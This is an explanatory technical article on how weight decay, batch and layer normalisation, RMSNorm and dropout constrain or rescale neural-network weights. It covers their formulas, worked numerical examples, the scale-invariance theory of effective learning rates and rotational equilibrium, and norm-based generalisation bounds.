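# How weight decay, batch normalisation, layer normalisation and dropout constrain the weights of neural networks

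## The four techniques and what it means to constrain weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the unit's activation, feeds the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

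Weight decay, batch normalisation, layer normalisation and dropout are standard additions to training. Researchers introduced some to prevent overfitting and others to speed up training, but all four affect how large the weights grow or how freely the network can use them.

### Training, weight norm and capacity

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its gradient, and the learning rate η scales the move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating the gradient at each step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples.

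Most current training uses a refinement of this rule. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each step moves a weight by roughly η whatever the scale of its gradient. Muon, a newer method for the weight matrices of hidden layers, orthogonalises the running average of the gradient matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

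The weight norm measures the size of a weight matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a matrix with entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5.

A network's capacity is the size or complexity of the set of functions it can fit under a given limit on its weights. For example, if a network has one weight, y = wx, and w must stay between −1 and 1, it cannot produce a line steeper than slope 1, even if a steeper line would fit the data better. The limit has removed the steeper lines from the set.

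A network with high capacity can fit chance patterns in its training sample as well as real ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's error on its training data and its error on new data. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training images and 7% of new ones has a gap of 5 percentage points. The classical argument for constraining weights is that smaller weights reduce a network's capacity, which in turn reduces the gap.

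The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to its capacity in this sense. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained a network with more than 65 million weights on only 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With dropout and a cap on the weights, it mislabelled 0.95% of new digits, while the best comparable networks without dropout mislabelled about 1.6%.

### Weight decay

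One common form of weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, the L2 penalty. Training then minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where L is the original loss, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the decay coefficient. The penalty contributes λw to the gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent, with g the gradient of L, becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The right-hand side shrinks every weight slightly and adds an ordinary update. Decoupled weight decay is defined by this expression. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and passes only g to the optimiser.

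Under plain SGD, an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay have the same effect. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that under Adam they differ. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by its typical size, and if the penalty is added to the gradient, Adam scales the penalty down too. For example, if two weights both equal 1, λ = 0.1 and their typical gradients are 10 and 1, the L2 penalty pulls the first towards zero by about 0.01η and the second by about 0.1η. Decoupled decay pulls both by 0.1η. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty coefficient reproduces decoupled decay for an optimiser that rescales different weights by different amounts. AdamW, their version of Adam with decoupled decay, cut test error on image datasets by a relative 15%. They presented decoupling as a return to the original weight decay described by Hanson and Pratt in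 1988, which shrank the weights directly. Common software libraries had implemented only the L2 penalty, often calling it weight decay.

A single decoupled step looks like this. Let the weights be 3 and 4, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

- The product ηλ is 0.0001, so decay multiplies both weights by 0.9999. They become 2.9997 and 3.9996, and the norm falls from 5 to 4.9995.
- Adam then moves each weight by about 0.001. Suppose it lowers the first and raises the second. The weights end at 2.9987 and 4.0006, with a norm of about 4.9997.

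Decay moved each weight less than half as far as the gradient update did. But decay pushes weights toward zero at every step, while gradient updates partly cancel. 10,000 such steps of decay alone would shrink the norm from 5 to about 1.84.

In Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, λ is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step, with no factor of η, so a value of 0.1 would shrink every weight by a tenth at every step. In current usage, however, the learning rate η multiplies λ. Because the shrinkage depends on the product ηλ, Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, searches over η and ηλ together instead of tuning λ separately.

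### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation leaves the weights alone and rescales what they produce. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it to stop the distribution of each layer's inputs from drifting as the layers below it change, a drift they named internal covariate shift. For one unit, let x be its summed input, before the non-linear function. Batch normalisation computes the mean μ and variance σ² of x over the mini-batch, and then

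x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that training adjusts along with the weights. If a unit's summed inputs on four examples are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the variance 2, and the normalised values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

The scale γ and shift β preserve what the layer can represent. Without them, normalising the input of an S-shaped function, for instance, would confine it to the nearly straight middle part of the curve. When γ equals the standard deviation and β equals the mean, the layer recovers its original values exactly, so in principle the network can still compute everything it could before normalisation.

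During training, each example's value depends on the other examples in its mini-batch, which adds noise. For predictions, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data, so the output depends only on the input. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, they compute the mean and variance over all positions as well as all examples.

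### Layer normalisation and RMSNorm

Batch statistics are hard to use when mini-batches are small or when sequences, such as text, vary in length. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) therefore computed the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example. The rest of the formula is unchanged, including the learned scale and shift for each unit. Layer normalisation works with a mini-batch of one and performs the same computation in training and at inference.

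RMSNorm is a cheaper variant that skips the subtraction of the mean. It divides each summed input a by the root mean square of the layer's n inputs and multiplies by a learned scale g:

aᵢ ← gᵢ · aᵢ / √((a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n)

Layer normalisation recentres and rescales a layer's summed inputs, while RMSNorm only rescales them. For two summed inputs, 1 and 3, layer normalisation gives −1 and 1, and RMSNorm gives 0.45 and 1.34. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesised that layer normalisation works because of the rescaling and doesn't need the recentring. Their translation results were consistent with this. On two English–German test sets, a recurrent network scored 22.6 and 23.6 with layer normalisation and 22.4 and 23.7 with RMSNorm (on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations). Across their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64%.

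### Dropout

Dropout switches units off at random during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) first described the method, in a form that omitted half of the hidden units on each training case so that no unit could rely on particular other units being present. In the general form, each unit is kept with probability p and otherwise outputs zero, with a new random draw for every example.

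A correction keeps the average output steady. Either the trained network uses all its units with their outgoing weights multiplied by p, or training multiplies the surviving activations by 1/p and leaves the weights alone afterwards. With p = 0.8, a unit whose activation is 2 outputs 2.5 four times in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 2. (Many later papers write p for the probability of dropping a unit, so "p = 0.1" there means a keep probability of 0.9.)

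Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to reduce a layer's capacity, since only about pn of its n units are active on any example. To compensate, they proposed widening the layer to at least n/p units.

### Explicit and implicit constraints

A constraint is explicit if it is written into the objective or the update rule, and implicit if it arises as a side effect of training. Of the four techniques, only weight decay is an explicit constraint, and it does not cap the size of the weights. It pulls them toward zero at every update, but a strong enough gradient can outweigh that pull.

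Srivastava and colleagues combined dropout with max-norm regularisation, which puts a hard limit c, typically 3 to 4, on the norm of each unit's incoming weights. Whenever an update pushed the norm above c, they scaled the weights back down.

| Technique | What it touches | Constraint on the weights | When the trained network is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | The weights directly | Explicit | Does nothing |
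| Batch normalisation | One unit's summed inputs across a mini-batch | Implicit | Uses a fixed mean and variance |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | One layer's summed inputs within a single example | Implicit | Same computation as in training |
| Dropout | Random units | Implicit | Off, with weights or activations rescaled |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, recently used normalisation in place of a direct constraint on weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the network computes scores that set how much each word draws on the others, and these scores can grow until training breaks down. One remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weight matrices that produce the scores when the scores get too large. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the laboratory instead applied RMSNorm, a form of normalisation, to the vectors used to compute the scores, which made QK-Clip unnecessary.

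### Current practice

For language models, the usual decay coefficient is now λ = 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, call it a kind of default, although larger values did better in several of their own settings. The same value worked best for Muon in the tuning runs of *Muown* (2026), which compared four values between 0.01 and 0.3. According to the PyTorch documentation, the value carries over because Muon and AdamW can share a learning rate and a decay coefficient once Muon's updates have the same typical size as AdamW's.

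Weight decay also serves a purely numerical purpose under Muon. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes how, without weight decay, weight matrices grow beyond the range in which a common 16-bit number format is precise.

A model can apply weight decay to only some of its parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), decay applies to the weight matrices and the normalisation layers' weights but not to biases (the constants that units add to their sums) or scaling factors.

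RMSNorm is common in transformers, including DeepSeek's. Dropout is now used less in large-scale pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, usually seeing each passage once. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) show that the drop rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as GPT-2, and that recent open models report no dropout. Batch normalisation is still used in convolutional networks for images, where layer normalisation works less well, as *Batch Layer Normalization, A new normalization layer for CNNs and RNN* (2022) notes.

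### Restricted functions or a changed training path

Researchers still dispute why these techniques help. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, researchers understood weight decay mainly as a control on capacity when networks passed over the same data many times, but now credit it mostly with keeping optimisation stable in single-pass pretraining. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes the reason batch normalisation helps as debated.

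Ioffe and Szegedy's own experiment shows how hard the explanations are to separate. Their image classifier, Inception, needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. Adding batch normalisation alone reduced this to 13.3 million. They then raised the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout, cut the L2 penalty to a fifth and made several smaller changes, and the figure fell to 2.1 million. When they trained the original network at the higher learning rate, its weights grew until they overflowed. So batch normalisation changed how training ran, and it also seemed to partly replace the two techniques that they removed or weakened. Because they changed so many things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* (Grosse, 2021) argues that batch normalisation has several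 effects, and that which of them matters depends on the task, the optimiser and the architecture.

The dispute is over whether the techniques work by restricting the functions a network can represent or by changing the path of training, for example how far each step turns the weights or how much noise it carries. If they restrict the functions, the final weight norm should matter in itself, and any other method of reaching the same norm should bring much the same benefit. If they change the path, a well-chosen learning-rate schedule should reproduce the benefit with no limit on the norm. The first explanation is harder to defend for normalised layers, because multiplying all their weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so a limit on the norm excludes no functions. Both explanations could still be true in different layers of one network.

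Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Proofs show what a small norm or injected noise implies for a given kind of layer, usually in networks much simpler than those used in practice. Some experiments replace weight decay with something that should imitate it, while others remove normalisation layers or hold the norm fixed and leave the rest of training unchanged. Large training sweeps vary the decay coefficient or the dropout rate over many runs. They are good at showing how much a technique helps but provide much weaker evidence of why. Researchers also measure properties of trained networks, such as the rank of the weight matrices (the number of independent directions a matrix uses). These measurements are most informative for matched runs, which share a starting point and data and differ in one specified way.

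## Proofs for normalised layers: weight size as a control on step size

When normalisation follows a weight matrix, multiplying the weights by any positive number leaves the network's output, and so the loss, unchanged. This scale invariance determines much of what the size of the matrix can do, as a few lines of algebra show. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what it means for weight decay, and most of the proofs that complete the argument appeared by 2020. They lead to the claim that weight decay in such a layer sets how far the weights turn at each training step, without limiting what the network can compute.

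### Rescaled weights, unchanged output

In the earlier example, batch normalisation turned a unit's summed inputs of 2, 4, 4 and 6 into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all the unit's weights double, the summed inputs become 4, 8, 8 and 12. Their mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalised values stay the same. (The tiny constant ε in the formula makes this very slightly inexact.)

Let L(w) be the loss as a function of this unit's weight vector w, with the rest of the network fixed. Then L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c.

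1. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Lengthening w without turning it does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along w.
2. The gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Differentiating both sides of L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so weights twice as long have a gradient half as large.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) uses a toy loss with two weights, L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²). At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (2, 2) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient halves to (0.25, −0.25).

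### Every plain gradient step lengthens the weights

Since the step −ηg is at right angles to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new norm:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

The last term is never negative, so plain gradient descent can only lengthen the weights. Longer weights turn more slowly because their gradient is smaller and because a step of a given length turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. In the toy example with η = 0.1, a step from (1, 1) turns the weights by 0.05 radians (a radian is about 57 degrees), while a step from (2, 2) turns them by 0.0125 radians, a quarter as much.

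To write this generally, let G be the norm the gradient would have if the weights had norm 1. The actual gradient then has norm G/‖w‖, and for small steps

angular step ≈ η‖g‖/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²) · G

The effective learning rate for plain gradient descent is η/‖w‖². Adam and Muon rescale the gradient, so the length of their updates hardly depends on ‖w‖. This removes one of the two slowing effects, so their effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

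*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026), a preliminary report, derives how fast the weights grow without weight decay, assuming exact scale invariance. After t steps at a constant learning rate, the norm grows in proportion to t^(1/4) under plain SGD and t^(1/2) under Muon. Growth is slower under SGD because its updates shrink with the gradient, while Muon's do not. Substituting these rates into the formulas for the angular step gives about 1/√(2t) for SGD and 1/√t for Muon. After a million steps, either optimiser would turn the weights by about a thousandth of a radian per step, whatever constant learning rate it used. Without weight decay, normalisation therefore makes the angular step shrink during training even when the learning rate is constant.

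### Weight decay and the equilibrium norm

With weight decay, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. The shrinkage acts along w and the gradient step acts across it, so the squared norm changes as follows:

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Because ηλ is small, decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of the squared norm at each step. The gradient step adds a fraction (η‖g‖/‖w‖)², which is the square of the angular step. The norm stops changing when the two fractions are equal:

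(angular step)² = 2ηλ, so angular step = √(2ηλ)

Neither the gradient nor the size of the layer appears in the result. A layer with large gradients grows to a larger norm, and the larger norm cancels the effect of the gradients. Substituting ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖ gives the equilibrium norm itself:

‖w‖ = (ηG²/(2λ))^(1/4) for plain gradient descent

For an Adam-like optimiser without momentum, each of the C weights moves by about η per step, so the update adds η²C to the squared norm. Balancing that against the loss of 2ηλ‖w‖² gives

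‖w‖ = √(ηC/(2λ)) for updates of fixed size

The angular step is again √(2ηλ), because the fractional growth from the update and the fractional shrinkage from weight decay balance in the same way for any update perpendicular to the weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, common values for language models, a typical weight settles at a size of √(0.001/0.2) ≈ 0.07, and the weights turn by about 0.014 radians per step before any correction for momentum.

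Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) reached √(2ηλ) by the same balancing argument in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*. They concluded that weight decay in a normalised layer only corrects for the weight growth caused by finite steps. With infinitely small steps, the gradient would move the weights around a sphere without lengthening them.

Van Laarhoven assumed that the weight norm reaches its balance point because training converges. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, objected that at the balance point the weights still turn by an angle of √(2ηλ) at every step, so training has not converged. They proved that the norm approaches the balance point at a geometric rate if ηλ is small and G² keeps a roughly steady average over short stretches of training. They checked the result on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001.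 In the convolutional layer they examined, the measured norm and angular step closely followed the predictions.

### A worked case

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.0005, standard values for small image classifiers, the angular step at equilibrium is √(2ηλ) = √0.0001 = 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree.

The time to reach equilibrium follows from the recursion for the squared norm. Under plain SGD with constant G, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps. After 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps, less than 2% of the gap remains. With G = 1 the equilibrium norm is 3.16, and two starting points give these predictions:

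| Step | Norm, starting at 1 | Angular step | Norm, starting at 10 | Angular step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 10.00 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 0.023 | 9.52 | 0.0011 |
| 5,000 | 2.82 | 0.013 | 7.82 | 0.0016 |
| 20,000 | 3.15 | 0.010 | 4.10 | 0.0060 |
| 40,000 | 3.16 | 0.010 | 3.19 | 0.0098 |

Weights that start too small turn ten times too fast at first, but they recover quickly because large turns lengthen them. Weights that start too large recover more slowly, because only weight decay shrinks them. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, 20,000 steps with mini-batches of 128 are about 50 passes through the data, so a short training run could end before a layer with large initial weights reaches equilibrium.

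### Why the L2 penalty has no regularising effect of its own

Van Laarhoven argues that the classical reason for using an L2 penalty, that it makes the network prefer simpler functions, does not apply to normalised layers. Halving the weights of such a layer leaves the network's function, and therefore its original loss, unchanged, but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeated halving can make the penalty as small as one likes without worsening the fit, so the penalty cannot favour one function over another, and changing λ does not change which function is best.

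λ does change the norm, and through it the effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven noted that a stronger penalty makes the weights smaller and so makes them change direction faster, although one would expect it to make training steadier. He tested this account by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 over a grid of η and λ values. Since the angular step depends on the product ηλ, the best learning rate should be inversely proportional to λ, and for SGD it was. When he rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect except at large values.

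His paper has two flaws that later authors corrected. It gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as √(η/λ), but its own formulas lead to √(ηλ), which Wan and colleagues use. It also treats the batch mean and variance as constants when computing gradients, which Chiley and colleagues call a faulty assumption. Neither flaw affects the main argument, because the gradient shrinks as a result of scale invariance alone.

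Weight decay could still improve performance on new data in another way, because training that changes the direction of the weights faster may end at a different solution.

### Weight decay as a rising learning rate

If weight decay in a normalised layer only changes the effective learning rate, then some learning-rate schedule should have the same effect without weight decay. Li and Arora (2019) proved in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that an exponentially increasing schedule does.

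The proof treats the weights and the learning rate together as the state of training. Suppose one run has weights w, learning rate η and gradient g, and another has weights cw and learning rate c²η. The second run's gradient is g/c, so its update is c²η · g/c = cηg, which is c times the first run's update. Its weights are therefore still c times the first run's after the step, and the two networks compute the same function now and after every later step.

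Now let weight decay multiply w by 1 − ηλ. Moving to an equivalent state restores the weights to their former length and divides the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)². So instead of shrinking the weights at each step, training can leave them alone and raise the learning rate by that factor. Without momentum, the rate at step t is

η_t = η(1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1)

In the worked case the learning rate grows by 0.01% per step. Momentum, which moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients, makes the growth much faster. With the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, Li and Arora's formula gives a factor of 1.481 per pass through CIFAR-10, or about 4 × 10¹³ over the 80 passes before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. The weights would also grow exponentially, which keeps the effective learning rate the same as in the ordinary run.

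Li and Arora trained a 32-layer convolutional network this way, and its accuracy closely followed that of ordinary training with weight decay. They had to hold the last layer constant because it is not scale-invariant, and the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation constant because they could otherwise grow until they overflowed. When the original schedule cuts the learning rate, exact equivalence also requires a one-time correction to the momentum, though leaving it out made little difference in practice.

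Although weight decay does not exclude any functions, it can stop training from settling on one. In the same paper, Li and Arora analysed a single linear layer trained to separate two classes. SGD reaches the best solution with either weight decay or batch normalisation alone, but with both, the error keeps returning to at least the order of √(ηλ), however large the mini-batch. Close to the solution, the gradients become too small to offset the decay, so the weight norm shrinks towards zero. This makes the gradients grow again until one step moves the weights away from the solution.

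### The intrinsic learning rate

Li and colleagues called the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate, since η and λ enter the angular step only as a product. They modelled SGD as a continuous process driven by random noise and derived how the effective learning rate changes over time. The influence of the starting values of η and the weight norm fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps.

The natural time scale is 1/(ηλ) because each step multiplies whatever remains of the initial weight vector by 1 − ηλ. At ηλ = 0.00005, about 37% of the initial vector remains after 20,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. The rest of the current weight vector comes from later updates.

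Li and colleagues tested how much a network's earlier training settings affect its later behaviour. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 under five random schedules of η and λ for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), then switched all five runs to the same values. The runs converged to similar accuracy, norms and effective learning rates. After a further cut in the learning rate and the removal of weight decay at epoch 1,000, all five reached about 95% test accuracy. From these results they proposed the fast equilibrium conjecture, that a normalised network's predictions, as well as its norms, settle within a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). The general theory of noisy gradient descent guarantees this only after a far longer time. The conjecture is an extrapolation from experiments, and their proof covers only the effective learning rate.

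### Equal turning rates across layers

The formula √(2ηλ) applies to each normalised weight vector separately and gives the same turning rate for all of them, so weight decay brings even layers with very different gradients and norms to the same rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) gave this state its name and derived it for several optimisers by assuming that gradient noise dominates each update, so that the weights follow a random walk. That is a strong simplification, but measured turning rates in ResNet-50 and a modified GPT-2 language model settled at the predicted values in every scale-invariant layer.

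This result may explain why decoupled weight decay works better than an L2 penalty under Adam. Adam weakens the penalty where gradients are large, so layers with different gradients turn at different rates. In an 18-layer image classifier trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, Kosson and colleagues found that turning rates varied between layers by a factor of about 30, equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 in learning rate. With AdamW, the layers turned at similar rates and the classifier was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate. Forcing equal turning rates on the L2 version roughly closed the accuracy gap. This is good evidence that uneven turning caused the gap in that network, but Kosson and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis for Adam in general.

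Optimisers such as Hyperball, which hold each matrix at a chosen norm, go a step further and make the turning rate a direct setting.

### Momentum

Most practical training uses momentum, so the update is generally not perpendicular to the current weights. Each gradient is perpendicular to the weights at which it was computed, but the running sum also contains older gradients, computed at older weights. Wan and colleagues proved that, for SGD with momentum coefficient α, the angular step becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) and the weights reach equilibrium about 1/(1 − α) times sooner. In the worked case, α = 0.9 lowers the angular step from 0.01 to 0.0073 radians and the settling time from about 20,000 steps to about 2,000.

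Cutting the learning rate disturbs the balance again. If η falls by a factor of k, the equilibrium norm falls by a factor of only k^(1/4), but weight decay limits how fast the norm can shrink. Wan and colleagues put the minimum wait at ln(k)(1 − α)/(4ηλ) steps, where η is the new learning rate. For ResNet-50 with λ = 0.0001 and α = 0.9, the norm needs at least 58,000 steps to reach its new equilibrium after a cut from 0.1 to 0.01, and at least 580,000 after a cut from 0.01 to 0.001. In their ImageNet run, the layers reached the new turning rate within 15 epochs of the first cut, but after the later cuts they had not reached it when training ended. Until they reach it, they turn more slowly than the equilibrium formula predicts. Dividing the weights by k^(1/4) when the rate is cut removes the delay.

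For AdamW, Kosson and colleagues derived an angular step of √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)), where β is the coefficient of Adam's running average of gradients. At β = 0.9, this is about 23% of √(2ηλ), so the language-model settings above give about 0.003 radians per step instead of 0.014.

A more general formula covers any pattern of overlap between updates. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization*, start from the exact change in the squared norm under decoupled decay. When successive updates point in similar directions, they lengthen the weights by more than their individual sizes suggest. At equilibrium,

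(relative step)² ≈ 2ηλ · (mean squared update) / (mean squared update + overlap with earlier updates)

Here the relative step is the update's length, including the factor η, divided by the weight norm. Older updates contribute less to the overlap term because weight decay shrinks them. If updates are unrelated, the overlap is zero and the relative step is again √(2ηλ).

The correction can be large. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW that adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients. In a 124-million-parameter language model, the slow average accounted for about 5% of the squared size of each update. Yet at the same constant learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, the weight norm grew to about six times its size under AdamW, and the weights turned about six times more slowly. ηλ therefore determines the turning rate only for a given optimiser.

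### The output layer and the learned gains

The last layer of a classifier or language model usually has no normalisation after it. If its weights double, the output scores double and the predictions become more confident. This changes the loss, so the gradient has a component along the weights. Kosson and colleagues showed that this component acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative. In ResNet-50 it partly cancelled the decay, so the last layer's weights changed direction more slowly than those of the other layers.

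*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) compares the weight norms of two scale-invariant layers with that of an unnormalised output layer in the same network, at a learning rate of 0.03 and decay coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Weight decay shrank the scale-invariant layers much more. In the output layer, unlike the scale-invariant ones, the loss can counteract the shrinkage, and a limit on the norm restricts the functions the layer can represent.

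The proofs also treat the learned scale γ of each normalisation layer, often called a gain, as fixed, but in practice training changes it. Van Laarhoven pointed out that in networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, the next normalisation layer cancels the scale of γ as well. In such networks, decay on the gains can have a direct effect only at the last layer.

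The gains also matter because weight decay is usually not applied to them. Their updates depend on η, while the turning rate of the weights depends on ηλ. Kosson and colleagues held ηλ at 0.0005 in a 20-layer classifier and varied η and λ in opposite directions, which changed how fast the gains and biases moved relative to the weights. Accuracy varied noticeably. When the gains and biases barely moved, accuracy was about the same as when they were frozen, and when they moved very fast, it fell. The intrinsic learning rate alone therefore does not determine the outcome of training, even in a network where almost every weight is scale-invariant.

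### Batch normalisation and layer normalisation

The proofs for batch normalisation apply only partly to layer normalisation. Under batch normalisation, rescaling a single unit's weight vector leaves the output unchanged. Under layer normalisation, as van Laarhoven noted, the output stays the same only if the whole weight matrix is rescaled by the same factor. Any biases must be rescaled with it, whereas batch normalisation removes a unit's bias when it subtracts the mean.

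In the earlier RMSNorm example, summed inputs of 1 and 3 became 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling the weights of both units leaves these values unchanged, but doubling only the first unit's weights gives summed inputs of 2 and 3, which normalise to 0.78 and 1.18. The relative sizes of the two units' weights therefore still affect what the network computes, while their common scale does not.

It follows that under layer normalisation the gradient is perpendicular to the matrix as a whole, but an individual unit's gradient may have a component along its own weights. Units in the same layer can then settle at different turning rates. Kosson and colleagues observed this in an 18-layer image classifier with layer normalisation on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. When they added weight standardisation, which normalises each unit's weights directly, the turning rates evened out and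 the classifier became significantly more accurate.

Batch normalisation's invariance to weight scale holds during training, but rescaling the weights of a finished network without recomputing its fixed mean and variance would change its predictions.

### Residual connections in transformers

In current language models, where the normalisation sits matters more than its type. Most are pre-norm transformers, in which each block normalises its input, applies its weight matrices and adds the result to a running vector h:

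h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h); W)

The normalisation comes before W, so nothing cancels the scale of W directly. Suppose h has norm 10 and the block adds a vector of norm 1. Doubling the block's last matrix doubles the norm of that vector to 2. The next RMSNorm rescales the whole sum, so the block's contribution remains twice as large relative to h.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, list further breaks in the symmetry:

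- In the attention layers, the value matrix and the output matrix multiply each other, so scaling both by c scales their contribution by c².
- The feed-forward layers multiply two projections together and use a non-linear function whose shape changes with the scale of its input.
- The scale of the word embeddings sets the starting size of h, which later blocks do not remove.
- The output matrix sets how confident the predictions are.

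Some weights can still be rescaled without changing the output. Normalising the query and key vectors, as DeepSeek-V4 does, cancels the scale of the matrices that produce them. If the network has a final normalisation layer and separate embedding and output matrices, multiplying the embeddings and the last matrix of every block by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. Scaling only one block's last matrix does change the output, and decay on that matrix weakens the block's contribution to h, much as it would in a network with no normalisation.

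For transformers, √(2ηλ) is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured. Kosson and colleagues found that turning rates in an ordinary GPT-2 were often close to the scale-invariant prediction. Li checked whether gradients were perpendicular to weights in 24 matrices of a small transformer, and found that the cosine of the angle between them was within a few thousandths of zero. This is limited support, because two unrelated random matrices with half a million entries would also have a cosine of about 0.001, and Li checked only one stage of training.

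Using the approximation to make new predictions tests it harder. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, treated transformers as scale-invariant and used a model of how the weight norms grow to predict how fast the weights turn. They could then explain why, under Adam and Muon, holding the learning rate constant before lowering it works better than a smooth cosine-shaped decline. An earlier theory based on the learning rate alone got this ordering wrong.

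Scale invariance may not fully explain why the approximation works. When Liu and colleagues froze the gains of RMSNorm, which brings the model closer to exact invariance, the average difference in loss between runs with matching effective learning rates was about 3.5 times larger. They do not identify the mechanism.

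## Proofs for layers without normalisation: when small weights mean a simple function

If no normalisation layer cancels the scale of a weight matrix, limiting the matrix's norm can rule out some functions the network could otherwise compute. This applies to the output layer of most networks and largely to the last matrix of each transformer block. The classical case for weight decay rests on two kinds of proof about such layers: generalisation bounds, which relate the generalisation gap to the size of the weights, and results that describe exactly which functions a network can produce with a small norm.

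### Norm-based generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound states that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the capacity of the network and shrinks with the number of examples. Older bounds measured capacity by counting weights, and they suggested that a network needs at least as many examples as weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, replaced the count with the size of the weights. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), covers networks with l layers of S-shaped units in which the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most A. For m training examples and n inputs, the extra term is of order

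(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √(log n / m)

where c is a constant. The number of units does not appear, so a huge network with small weights can still generalise. But the exponent grows quickly with depth. With three layers it is 6, and doubling A multiplies the term by 64.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved a version for the norm that weight decay shrinks. They measured capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, on average. For a network of d layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs) and inputs of norm at most X, it is at most

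2^(d−1) · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_d‖ · √(2X²/m)

This formula also does not depend on the width. With 50,000 examples, inputs of norm 1 and two layers of norm 5, it gives 0.32. Halving the norm of both layers gives 0.08. With ten layers of norm 5 it gives about 30 million, which is useless as a limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Neyshabur and colleagues also proved that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable if only the total norm of the weights is limited.

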